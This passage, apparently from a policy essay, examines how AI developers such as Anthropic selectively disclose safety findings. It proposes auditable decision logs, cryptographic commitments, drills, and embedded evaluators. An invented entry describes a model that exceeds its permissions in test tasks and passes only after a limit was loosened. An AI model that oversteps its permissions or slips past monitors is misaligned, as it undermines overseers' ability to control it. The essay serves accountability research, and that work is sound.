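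*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) later examined refusals that are easier to hide. The FDA sends these letters when an application is too deficient to review. Applicants disclosed only 16 of the 103 letters studied and 35 of the 644 reasons in them (about 5%). One explanation, based on Dye's argument, is that fewer investors expect news at the start of a review than at the end of a full one.

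FDA staff wrote both studies, and the agency had an interest in the result. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) presents the first study as part of an FDA campaign to release the letters. Deciding whether two statements match also takes some judgement, but differences in judgement are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Companies can give a misleading account without saying anything false, and this is the result that applies best to AI. Fact-checking a developer's announcements therefore won't reveal how much it has left out. Readers also can't assume that the most serious facts are the most likely to be disclosed. The 14% figure doesn't apply to AI developers, because the drug companies were reporting someone else's refusal, which is nearly always bad news for them. An AI developer reports its own decisions and can be proud of some of them. Lurie and colleagues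 could measure the omissions only because one agency had all the letters, and no agency has a full set of AI developers' internal reviews.

### What Anthropic left out in August

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive acknowledged this problem at his own company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised to give evaluators such as METR almost the same access as an employee. He wrote that Anthropic's published reports on its models and their risks already ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball drew attention to that sentence and argued that a company's account of its own incidents is incomplete even when nobody lies, because one of its employees decides where the account stops.

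METR soon found an example. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They could also read the private version of the August Risk Report and compare it with the published one.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its own research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied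 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a capability threshold at 2. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The public wording put the company below the threshold, but the private wording made it a close call.

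METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material, thought by November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told investors early that month that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and told them on 10 November that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

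"Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, just as the drug companies' statements were mostly accurate. But the omission matters to anyone judging the safety process. An outsider who sees no intervention has to ask whether there were any hard cases, and the public version in August made a hard case look easier than it was until the correction 12 weeks later.

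Several facts count in Anthropic's favour. It wrote down the more candid version and showed it to METR. It had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but it let METR publish the comparison. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, pointed out that Anthropic also used the same Risk Report to disclose the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters, which it had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that the company had revealed several alarming things it did not have to, and his opinion of it improved moderately, assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst. Outsiders cannot easily test that assumption, but the disclosures do suggest that Anthropic publishes more than a tenth of its bad news.

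### Most of the key evidence, redacted

The redactions in METR's own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were much larger. METR's evaluators estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

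METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable choices produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Someone who can see only these public results has no good way to tell whether Anthropic has passed a threshold of two.

The redactions probably made METR's conclusion look weaker than it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case in private than it could publish. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. However, METR reported that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation, so outside experts might have read some of it differently.

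METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In Dye's terms, this turns an omission readers would not have known about into one they can take into account. Disclosing redactions also lets readers compare assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

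A report without redactions can still leave out a great deal, and counting redactions would not reveal those omissions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any particular redaction in the February Risk Report. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not assess whether it was right to leave the details out.

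### Good reasons to withhold

Anthropic said it redacted confidential information from METR's assessment. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. The argument has some force even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because anyone worried that AI is advancing too quickly should not want every developer to learn the fastest methods.

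Other reasons for withholding information are less controversial. Anthropic pointed out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors. Anthropic lets METR publish without its approval, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. These include customer data, confidential legal advice and information about how the company builds its models, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

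An outsider can at least ask whether the stated reason fits the omission. Trade secrecy is a good explanation for removing training data and compute figures from METR's assessment, but a poor one for the softer wording in the August report. Anthropic had already told its rivals that its research was significantly faster, and they would have learned almost nothing more from reading that the speedup might exceed a factor of two. The same test applies to decisions. A developer rarely needs to hide that its reviewers advised against a launch, even when it needs to hide how a dangerous ability works.

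Before METR's assessment came out, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible instead of only a verdict. Otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly one. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. A subpoena would let lawmakers see what Anthropic omitted, but they would then choose which parts the public saw.

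### Are announced delays publicity?

Sceptics often dismiss an announced delay as advertising, and Amodei himself has described how a reputation for responsibility can help a company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers or the media. Mowshowitz worried that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may name whichever practice they think it wants to hear about, which would make such practices seem more valuable than they are.

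A company can benefit from publicity about a delay and still have made a real sacrifice. The publicity explains why the company disclosed the delay, but not whether its safety process caused the delay. To delay just for favorable headlines, Anthropic would have had to give up six weeks of pretraining in November, which is a large loss if the computers would otherwise have been in use.

The timing of some announcements also fits the theory badly. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public the day before DevDay, when OpenAI would presumably have preferred to talk about new products. Anthropic said nothing about its summer training pause for almost two weeks after OpenAI announced one, though it could have claimed credit for caution then if that had been its main aim.

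If the publicity theory is right and announcing an intervention brings in recruits and customers, a developer should announce nearly every one that it safely can. The published interventions would then be close to the full number, which should worry defenders of these companies more than their critics. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead "at many points", but the public can identify only a handful of these. Either the company has kept quiet about sacrifices that would have helped its reputation, or "many" overstates how often it made them.

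## What a checkable record contains and who can check it

A developer could remove much of the doubt that selective disclosure creates by logging every decision its safety process covers and letting someone outside the company read the whole log. The public would need only some totals from the log, and good reason to believe that it is complete and that staff wrote each entry when the decision was made.

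Cotra warned in September 2026 that talk of auditing AI companies was premature, because the companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. A decision log avoids part of this problem. An auditor can establish whether the reviewers advised against a launch on 12 February and whether the chief executive went ahead on the 16th, even though nobody has a settled method for proving that a model is safe.

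### What goes into an entry

An entry opens when someone first proposes to train, use or release a model, and it stays in the log even if the team later drops the idea. Proposals that pass without difficulty need entries too, so that readers can calculate how often the process intervenes.

Before testing starts, the product team records its plan, including the launch date, the customers and the safeguards, and the testers record which results would count against it. The reviewers later write their recommendation before they learn what the chief executive wants. Any reviewer who disagrees adds a dissent, because a recommendation supported by three of five reviewers is a weaker warning than a unanimous one. Whoever makes the final decision signs it and explains any departure from the advice. The record also lists the safeguards the company had to add, the dates, the costs, and any rule that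 changed while the decision was pending.

Here is an invented entry for a model called K.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | General release of Model K, including tasks that take it several hours |
| Plan, fixed 11 January | Launch to all customers on 2 March with the existing filters |
| Criterion, fixed 11 January | The model may exceed its permissions in at most 0.5% of 2,000 test tasks |
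| Rule change, 20 January | Head of safety raised the limit to 1%, a week after testing began, because the test counted some harmless slips |
| Findings, 9 February | 46 violations in 2,000 tasks (2.3%) |
| Recommendation, 12 February | Retrain and retest before release; withhold long tasks from ordinary customers for the first 30 days |
| Dissent | One of five reviewers wanted to restore the 0.5% limit |
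| Final decision, 16 February, signed by the chief executive | Accepted the retraining; rejected the restriction on long tasks |
| Reason for the difference | In a replay, a new monitor stopped 43 of the 46 violations; the restriction will apply if the monitor stops more than 0.2% of customers' tasks |
| Required safeguards | Retraining; the monitor on every long task |
| Retest, 11 March | 14 violations in 2,000 new tasks (0.7%) |
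| Outcome | Launched 16 March, 14 days late; a billing fault would have caused four of those days anyway |
| Cost | About $9 million in lost sales; 6% more computing per task |

The company could truthfully announce that it had delayed Model K by two weeks to meet its safety standards. The entry would show that the safety process had a real effect, causing ten days of delay and the addition of a new monitor. It would also show that the chief executive overrode half of the recommendation, and that the model passed its retest only because the company had doubled the limit during testing.

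The change of limit may still have been reasonable. An evaluator could check by going through the 14 violations and removing the harmless ones. If ten or fewer remain, the model would have met the old limit. The executive's reason is also specific enough to test, because it will soon be clear whether the monitor stops more than 0.2% of customers' tasks.

### Figures that give no secrets away

Totals leave out most of what makes an individual entry sensitive. The next table gives invented totals for half a year.

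| Published figure | Total |
|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 40 |
| Decisions about models near or above a capability threshold | 12 |
| Proposals approved unchanged | 29 |
| Proposals withdrawn after a reviewer objected | 2 |
| Recommendations to delay, block or add a safeguard | 9 |
| Recommendations that leaders overrode, wholly or partly, towards release | 2 |
| Steps taken without a required review | 1 |
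| Decisions that depended on a rule changed while they were pending | 1 |

These figures don't identify any model, weakness or customer, but together they provide information that no AI developer now publishes. Reviewers objected to 11 of 40 proposals, and leaders overrode them in two of the nine cases that reached a decision. It would help to know how many of the 11 objections concerned the 12 hard cases. If only three did, reviewers didn't object to the other nine hard cases.

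Very small counts can reveal confidential information. If a company reports one block and has announced no cancellation, its rivals can infer that it has an unreleased model with a problem. To avoid this, the company could publish the count six months late or report blocks and delays as one total. It has much less excuse for combining the count of overrides with any other figure, since that count contains no technical information and is the one a company would most like to hide.

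When the company withholds something, it can follow a method Anthropic and METR have used. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. Five passages were redacted for publication, each with a stated reason, and METR gave its own view of the redactions. Readers therefore knew how many there were and whether an outsider thought them justified.

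### Preventing staff from writing the log afterwards

The simplest way to prove what a plan said on a given day is to give an outsider a copy that day. A company that doesn't want to hand over its launch plans can use a cryptographic commitment instead. It runs the document through a hash function, a public procedure that turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find a second document with the same fingerprint. The company publishes the fingerprint on 11 January and keeps the plan private. In March it shows the plan to an evaluator, who computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the published one.

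However, a rival might try to guess the plan by writing out every likely version, with launch dates from 1 to 31 March, and looking for a matching fingerprint. To prevent this, the company attaches a long random number r to the document d and publishes H(r, d), where H is the hash function. Without r, the rival can't test its guesses.

A dishonest company could also commit to three plans, with launches in February, March and April, and later reveal only the one that makes the launch look late. Linking the entries solves this. Each new fingerprint covers the previous one as well as the new document:

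h(n) = H(h(n−1), r(n), d(n))

Removing or replacing an entry then changes every fingerprint after it. An evaluator who asks to see the whole chain will find three plans for one launch.

The fingerprint proves only that a document existed by a certain date. It can't show that the developer intended to follow the plan, or that nobody had already tested the model in secret. Computing records help detect secret testing because they show when anyone first ran a test on the model.

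Clinical trials provide some evidence that fixed criteria are necessary even among people who mostly mean well. In 2004, An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared the protocols of 102 Danish trials with the published articles and found that 62% of the trials had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome. They could make the comparison because ethics committees held the original protocols.

AI testers need more freedom than a drug trial allows, since a new model may do something nobody thought to measure. A log can allow for this if the reviewers record each departure from the criteria and the reason for it. An evaluator who sees that nine out of ten departures favour release then has reason to investigate.

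### Finding the entries that are missing

Missing entries are a bigger danger than altered ones. An evaluator can find missing entries by comparing the log with records that staff keep for other purposes. The release history lists the model versions that customers could use, while computing records list training runs and show which models employees were using. Each version, training run and model in use should match an entry in the log. If 18 versions reached customers and the log has 15 release decisions, the evaluator needs to account for the other three. Two may be old models under new names, and the third may have skipped review.

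Such a comparison should have revealed the test of GPT-4 in India, but Microsoft ran that test, so an evaluator with access only to OpenAI's systems might have missed it. Partners that run a developer's models therefore need to open their records to evaluators too. The comparison would also show whether OpenAI's largest training run for later versions of Astra had already begun when the company put it on hold.

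An evaluator without time to check everything would do better to read every entry about a model near a threshold and randomly sample the rest than to randomly sample the whole record. If four of 40 entries are false, a random sample of ten has about a 70% chance of containing at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance drops to 25%, and that entry may concern the most important launch of the year.

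### Drills

If reviewers have never faced a hard case, even an honest and complete log can't show what they would do in one. A drill can test this by giving them a deliberately flawed proposal. An outside evaluator, or an auditor who reports to the board, should write the proposal and record the correct answer in advance. For example, the proposal might state that a biology filter covers every product, while an appendix lists a platform without the filter. This example is realistic, since Anthropic had a gap of roughly this kind for eleven months.

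A drill can reveal failures that routine records miss. In 2015, news organisations reported that undercover American investigators had got fake weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of 96%. Nobody could have calculated that rate from the number of items that screeners confiscate from ordinary passengers, because nobody counts the items they miss.

Reviewers who rejected every proposal would pass every drill, so the organiser should also include some sound proposals. Even if reviewers catch all ten of ten planted flaws, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar flaws they miss is about 26%.

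Passing a drill shows that the reviewers can recognise a planted flaw and are willing to object to it in writing. It provides very little evidence that the chief executive would stop a real launch, because the company loses nothing by stopping an invented one. The organiser could avoid telling the executive about the drill until the final decision, but it is hard to convince a chief executive that the company has a flagship model they have never heard of. A drill also needs a clear right answer, which real cases often lack. Reviewers who suspect a drill may take more care than usual, so the organiser should spread drills through the year and make them look like routine business.

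### Directors and staff as checkers

A company's directors are entitled to see the log and can act on it. They could have an internal auditor read it for them, provided the auditor reports to the board and the chief executive can't easily dismiss the auditor. The auditor would know where the company keeps its records and could examine them all year. An auditor with such a log could have corrected what Altman told OpenAI's board about the approval of GPT-4's enhancements.

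This arrangement is weak for outsiders because directors owe duties to the company and rarely gain from publishing its failures. An internal audit would improve the board's decisions more than it would inform the public.

Employees know things that no log contains, such as an objection that a manager persuaded a tester not to write down. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has protected some employees from retaliation. It covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the most serious risks, if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

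Someone who discloses an ordinary override might not qualify for whistleblower protection, since a chief executive who rejects the reviewers' advice may break no law and create no obvious catastrophic danger. Employees also usually know about a few cases rather than the totals. A developer can make better use of what they know by letting the reviewers and testers read each finished entry and confirm that it reports their advice correctly.

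### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In Amodei's September essay, the role includes verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and assessing both the finished products and how the company trains its models. Checking a decision log would fit the first of these duties.

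Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun receiving this access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk. It has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

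METR is fairly independent of Anthropic financially. Anthropic does not pay it, and it accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its funding comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard, but it depends on Anthropic for the laptops, desks and logins it needs to do this work.

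METR also has a stronger right to publish than it used to. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from. Under the October terms, Anthropic gave up the veto but still decides whether something falls into a category it may redact, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out.

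The terms of individual assessments still need checking. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and stated that the company had been entitled to redact *any* non-public information, a much broader right than the one in the announcement. This is most likely because METR's staff had started in August under an earlier agreement.

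Even under the broader right, parts of a decision log should be easier to publish than research data was, because knowing the date of a recommendation or the number of overrides wouldn't help rivals speed up their own work. Legal advice is the exception. It is one of the October categories, according to Сизов, and it was what Murati and Altman disagreed about in the case of GPT-4 Turbo. If lawyers advise on whether a model needs a review, a company could keep that part of the log from the public. To prevent this, a named executive should record the decision after the lawyers give their advice.

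Gyges, who considered METR too close to Anthropic before these terms came out, compared its staff with accountants. Accounting rules would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client, and METR shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Gyges also complained that METR has too few people.

The complaint about closeness is reasonable, but METR's public criticism of Anthropic's February and August Risk Reports weakens it. Some of the objections were quite detailed. For example, METR thought a staff survey in the February report provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Six people is a small team to assess every risk at a large developer, but they could read 40 log entries and interview the reviewers behind the difficult ones.

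According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that access isn't enough, because evaluators also need relevant expertise, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. A common template for decision logs would make comparison easier. "Two overrides in nine recommendations" would mean much the same at each developer if they all used the same definitions.

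So far the arrangement covers one company in detail. By mid-October, OpenAI had not announced a plan for embedded evaluators, although Altman had welcomed the idea. Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR's published reviews of Anthropic have concentrated on the risks of its models and the pace of its research, not on how often its leaders follow internal advice.

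### Governments

A government can require every developer to open its log, including those that would never invite an evaluator, and can punish false entries. It can also protect secrets by law, and its inspectors can return even if the company doesn't want them back. But a government may have its own reasons to be lenient or harsh. It may want its national companies to beat foreign competitors, or it may be a large customer of the developer it inspects.

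Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, since METR has only an agreement and lacks the legal powers of bank examiners. Even with those powers, recording a warning doesn't ensure that a bank fixes the problem. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had identified problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

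Governments could combine the two approaches by guaranteeing access and funding for private evaluators. Anthropic aims to propose how this might work by 15 December 2026, according to EconoTimes.

### What the law requires in December 2026

None of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, or the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explicitly requires a record of blocks and overrides.

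| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties for the largest developers | Record of blocks and overrides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |
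| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar framework duties; report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against these developers since August 2026 | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each covered model; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not explicitly, though developers must keep track of key decisions |

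SB 53 covers some fields of the log indirectly. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public therefore learns that the rules changed, but not whether a launch was pending at the time. If a developer redacts a published document, it must describe the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

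The EU code comes closest to requiring a decision log. A developer must explain in its report on a model why the remaining risks are acceptable and how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and mitigation. A regulator could reasonably read this as covering a decision to override the reviewers, but the code has no separate field for their recommendation. The public usually sees a summary at most.

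All these rules cover released models more thoroughly than unreleased ones. California requires a public report when a new model is deployed, and the EU requires its reports by the time a model goes on the market there. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, neither rule required it to publish a report on the model. Regulators can therefore learn little from the current requirements about how often a safety process stops a model.

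A developer could close the gap by committing in its framework to keep the log. Failing to keep it would then violate SB 53, with a penalty of up to $1 million. That is a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which expected a valuation above $2 trillion when it went public, but an official finding that it had broken its own rules would be embarrassing. However, companies may avoid making specific promises if the law can enforce them. A law requiring every developer to keep the log would remove this incentive to be vague.

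Legislation may move in that direction. Amodei proposed in November that a law on frontier AI should include five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace development. Evaluators with a legal right of access would still need something to inspect, and requiring developers to keep a log would add little to the burden of such a law.

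### How a company could game the log

A product team that wants credit for a safety delay can enter a launch date it never expected to meet. A cryptographic commitment doesn't prevent this, because it only shows that the date wasn't changed later. An evaluator can compare the plan with the dates the team gave customers and the computing capacity it reserved. The evaluator can also compare the delay with ordinary lateness. If launches without a safety intervention are 12 days late on average, a 14-day safety delay is probably mostly normal slippage. A team that gives everyone the same false date could still go undetected, but it would frustrate its customers and waste the capacity it reserved.

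A bigger danger is that people will stop writing down their concerns. In 2023, an American judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' internal chats for a lawsuit. Many of the chats disappeared after 24 hours by default, and some employees had deliberately used them to discuss sensitive subjects. Staff at an AI company who expect an evaluator, a regulator or a plaintiff to read their objections have the same incentive to raise them in person instead.

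Requiring every reviewer to submit a written opinion, even if it is only "no objection", makes it harder to hide that a reviewer said nothing. Evaluators can also ask reviewers in private interviews whether the log omits any concern they had. Lawmakers could limit the use of recorded dissents in lawsuits, much as American law already protects some hospital reports about medical errors, but this might make it harder for people harmed by a model to prove their case. No rule can capture every conversation, so a log will always understate informal disagreement.

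Evaluators can also be too gentle because they want to be invited back. Gyges's most convincing complaint was that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations with the four companies had affected the process. Companies could withdraw quietly, and METR set a high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the absence of a criticism from such a report is weak evidence that there was nothing to criticise.

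A developer could reduce this pressure by agreeing to a fixed term of several years and promising that either side may explain publicly why the agreement ended early. It could also have a second evaluator re-examine some of the first one's conclusions. Evaluators would still depend on the developer to renew the agreement, and only a legal right of access would remove that dependence.

Finally, published counts tend to become targets. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, researchers found a cluster of patients leaving the department just before the deadline. Reviewers at an AI company would soon send back proposals over trivial faults if bonuses depended on "safety interventions", or recommend only what the chief executive already wants if bonuses depended on few overrides. Companies should keep both counts out of pay and performance reviews. They can't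 stop journalists and investors from ranking them by the totals, so the evaluator should publish a judgement of severity with each count. If there were nine recommendations in half a year, readers need to know how many led to changes comparable to Model K's retraining and how many only sent a form back for a missing signature.
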